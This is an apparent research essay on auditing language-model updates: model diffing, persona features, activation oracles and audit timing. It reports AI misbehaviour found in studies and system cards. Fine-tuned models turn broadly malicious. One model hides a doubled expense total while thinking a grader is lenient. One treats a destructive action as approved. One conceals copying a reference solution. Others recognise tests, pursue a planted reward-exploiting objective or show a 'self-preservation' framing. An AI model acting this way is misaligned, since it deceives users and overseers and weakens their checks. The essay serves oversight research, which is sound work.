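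The correction made a large difference in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new in the chat model, and most of them failed the check. With BatchTopK, most of the features labelled as new passed. Many responded to things that chat training would plausibly teach a model to recognise, such as harmful requests or false statements by the user. One feature responded to questions about the model's own experiences. Its strength was 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"

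Even the corrected crosscoder captured only part of what chat training changed. Minder and colleagues fed a mixture of base-model activations and crosscoder features into the later layers of the chat model, then measured how much its predictions still differed from the unmodified chat model's. All the features together closed 78 percent of this gap on the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59 percent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. An auditor who read only the features could therefore miss much of the difference in behaviour.

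A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one that is now active in different situations. The difference matters for an audit of goals, because auditors need to label a new concept but measure again when an old one is active.

Training the dictionary takes the most resources. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, looks for differences that nobody planted between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and between GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. Claude 4.1 Opus then wrote explanations of the features, and the researchers amplified the features that seemed relevant to behaviour to check their effects.

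### Refitting the dictionary at each stage

Stage-wise diffing gives each checkpoint its own dictionary. The auditor continues training the old checkpoint's dictionary on activations from the new checkpoint and tracks how each feature changes. Feature 500 in the new dictionary started out as feature 500 in the old one, so the auditor can compare the two directly.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies stage-wise diffing to a real change, in which developers extended language models to handle images. It argues that separate dictionaries can show features rotating or becoming more specialised, changes that a crosscoder would average away. This objection applies less to the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues used, because they give every feature a separate direction in each model. Stage-wise diffing requires both checkpoints to have the same architecture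 and vocabulary. Most post-training updates probably meet this condition, but a new generation of models may not.

Training a dictionary further can change its features even if the model stays the same, much as a new random seed does. As a control, the auditor can train the old dictionary on the old checkpoint for the same length of time and measure how far its features move, though this takes more compute.

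### Average differences on unrelated text

Another method takes less compute and requires no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through models before and after they were fine-tuned. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's middle-layer activations from the new model's and averaged the differences over all samples.

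To interpret this average, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and noted which words the model produced. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one Qwen model a strong preference for cats, and its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

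The researchers tested the method on 33 planted changes in seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the changes were false facts. The others were bad advice, a secret word that the model had to hide, and a love of cats. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received the method's results and could send five prompts to the old and new models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an investigator that had 50 prompts but not the results. With the results, the investigator described the fine-tuning correctly in detail in 30 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent without them.

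These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a product update. Every example in a narrow fine-tuning set has the same theme, so a model can reduce its training error by keeping that theme slightly active all the time. When the researchers removed the direction for that theme, the models' predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests the clear traces come from overfitting.

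Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the general topic. In a separate test, broad chat training left little or no trace. A broad update may therefore have changed something important even if an auditor finds nothing with this method.

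### Descriptions in words

Other researchers train a language model to explain the internals directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) inserts activations into a model's prompt in place of ordinary words and trains that model, called an oracle, to answer questions about them. The training set has about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the instructions in a system prompt, whether a statement is true, and what text came before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers applied each oracle unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the same model, so an auditor might be able to use one oracle for several updates.

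Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could interpret activation differences between original and fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT to give bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, and made half of the training data ordinary chat so that the changes would be less obvious. The oracle received the average activation difference and a fixed request to describe the text. An investigator using its answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, which meant recognizing the topic of the fine-tuning but not recognizing that something was wrong with the model. The method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* scored about the same but needed around 100 trial runs to tune its settings.

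The oracles are often wrong. On models that hid a secret word, they found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read model internals. They were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when they have little evidence. An auditor has to treat each answer as a guess and test it by other means.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) work with changes to the weights instead. They train a small add-on that, when attached to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe how it differs from the original. To train it, they made 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. One version, for example, mentioned American basketball whenever a prompt began with a certain three-digit code. The researchers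 trained the add-on on 4,660 of these versions and tested it on the other 100.

On Qwen3-4B, the add-on described the hidden topics without being given the codes, and its descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. The fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked directly. A second add-on, trained to summarise the news stories a model had been fine-tuned on, scored 4.22. But when the researchers swapped the tasks, the topic add-on scored only 1.25 on news stories and the news add-on 1.22 on topics. So to train an add-on, an auditor would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect and then create thousands of examples of it.

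Goel and colleagues also trained the add-ons to find the secret codes, but the add-ons recovered none of the 100 test codes in any of the five models. Knowing that a model has a hidden behaviour is useful even without the code that triggers it, but an auditor also needs the code to know when the model will misbehave.

### The persona feature in GPT-4o

The case closest to an unwanted product update comes from OpenAI. Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about programming, health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers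 on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model gave a user who needed money quickly suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, expecting that the concepts behind the broad change already existed there.
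2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts designed to reveal misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
3. They amplified each of the top 1,000 features in the original model to see whether this caused misalignment, and suppressed the promising ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether this reduced it.
4. They interpreted the ten features with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activated them most.

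The strongest of these features was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others tested. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm or satire.

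This suggests an explanation for the surprising spread of bad behaviour. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. When fine-tuning rewards wrong answers, the model can easily produce them by making an unpleasant character more active, but this character also behaves badly in other situations. A reasoning model that OpenAI trained to write insecure code sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, which gives this explanation some independent support.

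The most useful result for auditors is that the feature sometimes gave an earlier warning than behavioural tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment became measurable at 25 percent incorrect answers for health advice and 75 percent for code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 percent, when the models scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but passed the main misalignment test.

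A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after only 35 steps of training on secure code. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it. To see how much this had helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An auditor who read all 100 descriptions might have become suspicious, but would have needed some idea of what the misbehaviour was before testing which features caused it. The researchers also point out that their fine-tuning was short and narrow, unlike a realistic round of post-training.

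### Checking known traits after an update

Some features increase only because an update covers a new subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data about the same subject. Suppose a feature for medical language rises by 5 in both models, while a toxic persona feature rises by 4 in the misaligned model and by 1 in the harmless one. Subtracting the harmless model's increases leaves 0 for medical language and 3 for the persona. An outside auditor would need the developer's help to do this for a product update, because someone has to train the second model on comparable data.

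A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers compute it by subtracting one average activation from another. Chen and colleagues studied persona vectors in 2025 as a way to control such traits during fine-tuning. After an update, the auditor runs the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts and compares their average positions along the vector. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 2), the position rises from 1.4 to 2.5.

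The same direction can help predict a shift before training. The developer runs the current model on the proposed training answers and on the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, the developer should expect training on them to make the model more sycophantic. This check might have flagged the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, though that update used reinforcement learning, so there was no fixed set of answers to inspect.

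A shift along a persona vector doesn't prove that the corresponding trait caused the change in behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this objection to a study that relies on such measurements, and reports interventions with matched random directions as controls. It also extracts its persona directions before creating any misaligned model, so auditors could find and test some of the relevant directions during the first audit and then monitor them after every update.

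### Comparisons of real updates

The evidence on real updates is less encouraging. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. They collected both versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model list the differences, group similar ones and summarise each group in a sentence. They also ran the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that appeared more often in one version's answers. Both methods used only the text of the answers, so neither examined Gemini's internals.

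They found undocumented changes. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. The stable version was more conversational. These differences concern style and reveal little about what either version is disposed to pursue.

The same methods missed a planted change that would have mattered more. Kempf and colleagues used a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods reported that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, but missed the assumption, which almost never showed in answers to ordinary prompts. Karvonen and colleagues could read the assumed gender from activations in models trained to hide it, and one of their simpler oracles reached 91 percent in its best configuration. But they asked the oracle directly about gender, so the result shows that internal access can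 confirm a suspicion an auditor already has.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows the internals of open models through real post-training. It measured how well OLMo-2-7B recalled information from its prompt and how well a probe could read the same information from its activations. Fine-tuning on examples reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Two further stages of training hardly changed either figure. In this case, an auditor comparing the internals across stages would have found the one that changed recall most.

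Reinforcement learning on code gave a different result in a related model, Olmo-3-7B. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's recall on a demanding version of the task fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the accuracy of a newly fitted probe showed no trend. The study notes that the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the encoded information stayed the same. But the model can clearly get worse at using information without an obvious change in probe accuracy.

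Real updates can also change several things at once. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines 18 pairs of models, seven of which differ in configuration as well as weights. For example, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developers changed how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how much earlier text each layer could use directly. If activations differ between these versions, the comparison alone can't show whether retraining or the new configuration caused the difference.

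### A changed feature is not a changed goal

All these methods produce a list of differences, and the auditor still has to work out what they mean for the model's goals. In GPT-4o, amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. Models trained on different wrong answers also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature matched any of them. Wang and colleagues showed that these features affect behaviour, but not that the model had acquired a lasting aim to harm people. An easily activated character would explain the same results.

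An update can also change a model's goal without adding a feature to the list. Suppose a model represents both the user's approval and the accuracy of its answer, and an update makes approval count for more when the two conflict. Both concepts and their directions could stay the same. The auditor would find the change only by testing such conflicts and intervening on each concept to see which has more influence.

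The clearest difference may also not be the most important one. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues compared chat models containing planted false facts with base models, so the difference included all of the chat training. The investigator identified the planted facts about as well as before. This helps anyone looking for narrow changes, but it also means that a small, repetitive part of an update can hide much broader training. An auditor who stopped after explaining the clearest difference would have missed most of what had changed.

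### Which checkpoint to compare with

An auditor who follows a series of releases can compare each one with its predecessor or with the last checkpoint that received a full audit. Comparing neighbours is easier because they differ less, but the errors add up. Let a be the probability that the first audit was right, and m the probability that an update makes one of its claims false without the comparison showing it. If these errors are independent, the probability that the claims still hold after n updates without an alarm is roughly

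a × (1 − m)ⁿ

With a = 0.9 and m = 0.02, this falls to 0.54 after 25 updates. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured m for goals. Cursor can release 25 checkpoints of Composer in about a week, though each probably changes the model less than an ordinary product release.

Comparing the newest checkpoint directly with the audited one can also miss something, but it adds only one chance of error instead of 25. In this example, the direct comparison is better unless its chance of missing an important change is above 40 percent, which could happen if the two checkpoints have become very different. Wang and colleagues, for instance, expect that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders instead of an ordinary dictionary.

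Gradual changes are another reason to compare each new checkpoint with the audited one, for features as well as for rotating concept directions. If a sycophancy feature becomes 4 percent more active with every update and the auditor investigates increases of 10 percent or more, they will never detect the change by comparing consecutive checkpoints, but will detect it at the third update by comparing with the audited checkpoint.

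Comparing neighbouring releases is still useful for finding which update caused a change. An auditor can first compare each release with the audited checkpoint, and compare the releases in between only when something has changed. This requires the developer to keep the audited weights available for as long as anyone relies on the report. Once the model has changed too much for the auditor to interpret the difference, the new checkpoint needs its own audit.

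## Whether a full audit can be repeated for every release

The safest rule would be to repeat the whole audit whenever the weights change, but whether anyone can do that depends on how long an audit takes and how long a model stays in service. Anthropic describes examinations of its own models in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and several cards from 2026 include detailed analyses of a model's internals. These are not independent audits, but they show what a developer with full access manages to do before a release.

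### What a full audit involves

Judging from the cards, a full audit first requires tools that fit the model, such as probes, a sparse autoencoder or a system that describes activations in words. The auditors run these tools over transcripts (records of what the model read, wrote and did), pick out the suspicious ones and read them. They also change the model's internal state to test whether a concept affects its behaviour. Finally, they compare the results with behavioural tests and training records.

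Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that the alignment assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. That is at least twelve and a half eight-hour days for one person, or two and a half for five people if they could divide the work perfectly. Much of the assessment was behavioural, so examining the model's internals took less time than this, but the figure presumably leaves out the time spent developing the tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions only "many person-days".

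Some findings take far more work than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model's reply to the user gave the tool's result as 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie. They built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another on the way to an output. The graph showed that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the false statement.

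An auditor who looked only at the list of active features would have misidentified the cause. Finding the actual cause required a separate analysis of a single transcript, the kind of work that is hardest to repeat every few weeks.

### Which checkpoints Anthropic examined

Anthropic's cards describe the final version of a model unless they state otherwise. For the internal analyses, they often do state otherwise:

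| Model | Analysis | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Sparse autoencoder | Trained on one checkpoint from post-training, reused on others |
| Opus 4.6 | Activation oracle | Trained on an early checkpoint, reused on later ones |
| Opus 4.6 | Search for hidden messages in the written reasoning | A late checkpoint, but not the final one |
| Mythos 5 | Probes for known concerns | Every transcript during most of post-training |
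| Mythos 5 | Study of whether the model expects to be graded | A different version of the model |
| Opus 5 | Descriptions of activations in words | Largely an early checkpoint |

Reusing the Opus 4.6 tools was the kind of transfer test an outside auditor would run. Anthropic checked that the dictionary's reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable across checkpoints. This suggests the dictionary could still rebuild activations, but Galichin and colleagues found that features can start firing at different times while reconstruction stays good. For the activation oracle, Anthropic reports only that its explanations remained relevant and useful.

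The search for hidden messages tested whether the model encoded extra information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers retrained the base model on 11,000 maths transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase, and the two versions did about equally well. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint because the test took so many resources, and argued that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by then. This argument is sensible for a habit that builds up slowly, but it would not cover a disposition that appeared in the last few days of training.

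A model's dispositions can change between checkpoints. An early version of Opus 4.6, given a prompt in the format of a well-known safety experiment, sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in that experiment. The final model no longer did this on the same prompt, but the activation oracle still produced descriptions that mentioned Jones Foods, so the model had kept the association without mentioning it in its output. A report on the early checkpoint would still have been right about this association, but not about the final model's behaviour.

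For Opus 5, Anthropic had an automated investigator use a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts that other monitoring had flagged. Six themes recurred. In one, the model represented its task as something a grader would score, even when nobody had mentioned a grader. While checking an expense claim, the model wrote in its reasoning that two rules would count the same receipt twice and that it would note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at that point included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient". The final answer used the doubled total and did not mention the overlap. In another theme, the model represented the user as having approved a destructive action when the user had not.

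These findings would help anyone auditing Opus 5, but they come from an earlier checkpoint, so an auditor would have to look for the same patterns again in the released weights. The depth of the examination also varies, with about twenty pages on internal analyses in the Mythos 5 card and about four in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and it says it may skip some expensive capability studies for models that do not advance the frontier. So even the developer with the most detailed cards discussed here does not repeat every study for each release.

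OpenAI's study of persona features in GPT-4o is comparable in depth, but the researchers examined models they had deliberately made misaligned, not a model they were about to release.

### Signs of time pressure

While preparing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could have influenced its own evaluation in this way. It thought the risk was small because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to debug the software used to look for that evidence.

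For the next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section. According to longform.social's summary, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the review noted that staff had prepared the assessment under time pressure and that questions about the model's awareness of being tested remained open. Anthropic broadly agreed. Mythos 5 later reviewed the Opus 5 card in a similar way and flagged problems including inconsistent references to checkpoints, and Anthropic revised the draft.

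Small errors also got through. Sixteen days after the release, Anthropic corrected the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the level of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The main text had already given the correct level, so the assessment did not change. A less hurried process would probably catch this sort of mistake.

The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Claude Opus 4.6*, concluding that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal tests and that the company now relies largely on impressions. The second part of *Claude Opus 4.6* accepts that releasing the model was correct, but argues that the process is breaking down and is not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. This criticism covers the whole evaluation, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but it fits the analyses of model internals less well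 because Anthropic expanded some of them considerably between February and June.

### How fast auditors find a planted goal

Researchers can test whether the hours spent on an audit are enough only if someone already knows what the audit should find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their known errors. Four teams, who had not been told the objective, had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed.

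Three days is encouraging but optimistic for a commercial model. The objective was certain to exist, and the training data contained documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit, so a good search could reveal the answer directly. A developer may not let an outside auditor search its training data, and there would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. The experiment also involved only one model.

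Automated agents are quicker and less reliable. When Anthropic's researchers let agents play the same game, a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The best result in AuditBench was 58 percent, but the two tests used different hidden behaviours, tools and investigators. Finding nothing would not be good evidence in either case that a model has no hidden goal.

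### The cost of refitting a dictionary

If old tools no longer fit, the auditor also has to train new ones. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more. To test whether that many are needed, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. The study covers four types of autoencoder and three language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

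The small dictionaries rebuilt activations nearly as well as the large ones. The gap was modest even with 5 million training tokens, a hundredth of the usual amount, and almost disappeared with 25 or 50 million. But the small dictionaries' features were different. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features trained on 5 million tokens had a strict match in the large dictionary, compared with 29 percent of those trained on 50 million.

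More data would probably not close the whole gap, because dictionaries also differ between random seeds, as Paulo and Belrose found. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, but the proof assumes that there is only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, dictionaries can still learn different ones even with more data.

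How far a refit can be scaled down therefore depends on what the auditor wants from it. A small dictionary should be enough to search a new checkpoint for anything unusual, but not to carry over last month's labels, because most of the labelled features will have no counterpart in it. More data did not reliably make features easier to describe. Choosing more varied activations did so in 79 percent of comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse.

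Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models of moderate size. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU hours for their larger activation oracle, which eight GPUs would finish in a little over eleven hours if the work divides evenly. Refitting may take much more computing time for frontier models, but labelling, checking causes and interpreting findings after training are still the slow part of an audit.

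### How much of the time an audit covers

Suppose a developer releases a model today, the audit starts at once and takes A days, and new weights replace the model after R days. The finished audit then applies for R − A days out of R, so the share of time under a completed audit is

coverage = max(0, 1 − A/R)

The maximum is needed because an audit that takes longer than R finishes after its model has been replaced. The three-day value of A is the time limit in the auditing game, and the 21-day value represents a slower audit with more causal testing. One example of R is the gap between two Opus releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and the card for Opus 5 followed 57 days later, on 24 July.

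| Interval between releases | Audit takes 3 days | Audit takes 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 57 days (Opus 4.8 to Opus 5) | 95% | 63% |
| 20 days (Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash) | 85% | 0% |
| 5 hours (Cursor's Composer, at its fastest) | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic releases Opus models far enough apart that a complete audit of each one looks feasible if three days are enough. Composer is updated so often that an audit would have to take fifteen minutes to reach 95 percent. Customers who stay on a fixed identifier are better off than the table suggests.

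Even with high coverage, audits can miss the days when they are most needed. A three-day audit that started with the rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have finished on the Sunday when OpenAI could already see the problem itself.

The formula also assumes that every completed audit is correct. If an audit finds a given problem with probability p, the share of time the problem is known is at most p × (1 − A/R). With a three-day audit, a 57-day interval and the 58 percent from AuditBench, that is about 55 percent. Halving the audit time would raise it only to 56 percent, while improving p to 0.8 would raise it to 76 percent. A 21-day audit that found 90 percent of problems would reach 57 percent, slightly better than the original three-day audit. The values of p other than 58 percent are invented, and AuditBench's planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than real ones.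 But for models that stay in service for two months, making audits more accurate helps more than making them faster.

### Holding back each release

The developer could avoid the gap by waiting for the audit to finish before serving the new weights. Every model in service would then have been audited, but each would reach users A days later. The interval between releases, R, need not grow, because the developer can work on the next model during the audit. If A is longer than R, two audits will overlap and the developer will need two teams.

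A full audit would have delayed the release of Opus 5 by three days or three weeks. Three days seems short beside the months of work behind a model, but three weeks is a serious commercial cost when a competitor can release in the meantime. Holding a release also delays any safety improvements in it. A rollback need not wait for a new audit, however, if an old one covers the restored weights. This could have been the case when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o.

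Composer could not work this way, because its training depends on fresh data from the current checkpoint. A three-day wait at every checkpoint would lengthen the cycle from five hours to 77.

A third possibility is for auditors to examine a late checkpoint while training continues, then check only what has changed once the final weights are ready. Much of Anthropic's internal work already follows the first step. Transfer tests and model diffing would be most useful in the second, a systematic comparison between the audited checkpoint and the released one. Anthropic did inspect the features whose activity changed most between several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found nothing particularly concerning. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had revealed a sharp rise in the model's awareness of being tested.

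### Will automation make audits fast enough?

There is a good case that a full audit can be repeated for every release. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic monitored features on a fraction of the transcripts from post-training. For Mythos 5, in June, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. For Opus 5, tools based on Opus 4.8 summarised about one and a half million training episodes. Various Claude models also read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. No human team could read at that rate. If models speed up releases by helping to build their successors, they can also help to audit those successors. Automated investigators can work in parallel, and they should improve as the models behind them improve.

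The main objection is that fast tools can miss what they were not built to find. In the Mythos 5 study of grader awareness, natural language descriptions suggested that the model often expected a grader to score its work and sometimes considered how to exploit this. Such descriptions can be hallucinated, so Anthropic compared them with directions obtained from pairs of prompts, and the two methods broadly agreed. However, Anthropic's sparse autoencoders did not detect the concept. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders' dictionary contained no suitable feature, or that the procedure for labelling features was not good enough. An automated audit that relied only on those autoencoders would therefore have missed the concept.

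Tools sometimes detect things they were not built to detect. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had copied a reference solution from the project's version history. The model left this out of its final report to the user, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it was presenting the copying as good engineering practice. Anthropic had not expected this probe to catch cheating. A broad set of probes may therefore detect more than it was designed for, but nobody can say in advance how much more.

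Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Different Claude models investigated the transcripts, summarised the training episodes and reviewed the report, and the model they were auditing came from the same company and had similar training. If one automated investigation misses a problem 42 percent of the time, five investigations that fail independently will all miss it about 1.3 percent of the time (0.42⁵). If they fail for a common reason, such as a tendency that all Claude models regard as normal, five investigations will miss it as often as one. The real rate is probably between the two. Pooling many agents helped in the auditing game, but the pooled agents still missed the objective more often than they found it.

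When Mythos 5 reviewed the draft Opus 5 card, it found a real omission. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that it passed on their claims without verifying them. But Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with Anthropic's internal records, so it could only find problems that someone, or some tool, had already recorded.

Repeated monitoring can also make the monitoring less reliable. Anthropic rightly never used probe scores directly as a training signal for Mythos 5, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed. Each fix is sensible, but over many releases the problems that survive will tend to be those the probes do not detect, so clean results will be weaker evidence that the model has no problems. Auditors could guard against this by planting a known behaviour in a copy of each new checkpoint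 and checking whether the automated tools still find it. That would add some fine-tuning to every audit, and it would only test for behaviours that resemble the planted one.

Automation will probably let auditors read enough material for each release. But developers most want to publish audits that find no problems, and automation has not yet made those audits trustworthy.

### Relying on behavioural tests instead

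A developer could also skip internal readings and spend all the available time on behavioural tests. These tests run on the released checkpoint without refitting, and nobody has to translate activations into concepts. Prompting also did best in AuditBench, and Anthropic says its earlier models have behaved in actual use broadly as it expected from tests before release.

The GPT-4o update is a better argument for wider behavioural testing than for interpretability. OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy because none of them measured it. A test with flattering and unflattering ways to answer would probably have caught it, and an internal probe for sycophancy would also have required someone to think of building it.

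Models can also recognise tests, which is a more serious difficulty. In one simulated pharmacy, Mythos 5 came across a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. In its reasoning, it identified the situation as "a classic agentic safety test" and then considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. When a model recognises a test like this, its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do in a real pharmacy.

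Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Opus 5 could tell a real transcript from a synthetic imitation of it. The model was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7 with the same prompts. Yet in the institute's main evaluation, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8 percent of cases. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good results represent the model's behaviour in use.

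Researchers can use internal methods to find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. They could not do this by adding more prompts. They get the direction by comparing two similar sentences, one about an AI being tested and one about an AI having a conversation. As a control, they suppress unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

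The results differed from model to model:

- In Opus 4.6, suppressing one such direction led to a moderate increase in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Blackmail and sabotage of research stayed near zero.
- In Opus 4.7, it increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. Mythos Preview's review, as quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, listed this among the concerns that had received the most attention inside Anthropic.
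- In Mythos 5, it did not change behaviour dramatically.

An auditor could not have predicted any of these results from the one before it, which is a strong reason to repeat the experiment for every release. Repeating it takes less compute than many other internal experiments, because the direction can be found from short prompts without training a new dictionary.

Results obtained by suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested are hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that this suspicion may be part of how a model recognises misuse, so suppressing it may also remove a legitimate defence. Researchers can only weakly suppress the direction representing the suspicion before the model's output starts to degrade. In a blackmail test with Opus 4.6, suppressing it almost eliminated written remarks about being tested, but an activation oracle still found signs of suspicion fairly often.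 When Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with natural language descriptions and by asking the model, the three measures were only weakly correlated.

Behavioural tests should therefore come first after a release, since they are fast and measure what affects users. Suppressing the model's awareness of the test is a useful addition. Neither requires the auditor to know the model's goals.

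### Known concepts and unknown goals

Internal audits can largely keep up with releases when they check for concepts that someone has already named. An auditor can re-derive the direction for test awareness from each new checkpoint, run probes for dishonesty or cheating on large numbers of transcripts, and reset the thresholds with a few hundred labelled examples. Most of this could happen within days. A small set of such checks might fit into Composer's five-hour cycle, alongside the tests that Cursor already runs, though nobody has published a trial of this.

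However, the available methods have not been shown to read a commercial model's goals reliably at any speed. In one example from the Opus 5 card, the model was working on a task that lasted several sessions and could leave notes for its future sessions. While it wrote them, the natural language autoencoder produced descriptions that mentioned "self-preservation", which would alarm an auditor looking for dangerous goals.

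Anthropic nevertheless did not regard the behaviour as concerning in itself. The descriptions were in the third person, as in a phrase about a self-preservation document, and did not express a wish to survive. The model may have represented the notes as something that preserves information from one session to the next. A more worrying reading, that the model has some tendency to protect its own continuity, is also plausible. To decide between the two, researchers would need to study situations where preserving itself conflicts with the user's task, and intervene on the model to find out which it favours. In the card, Anthropic describes the phrase as a recurring framing that deserves further monitoring.

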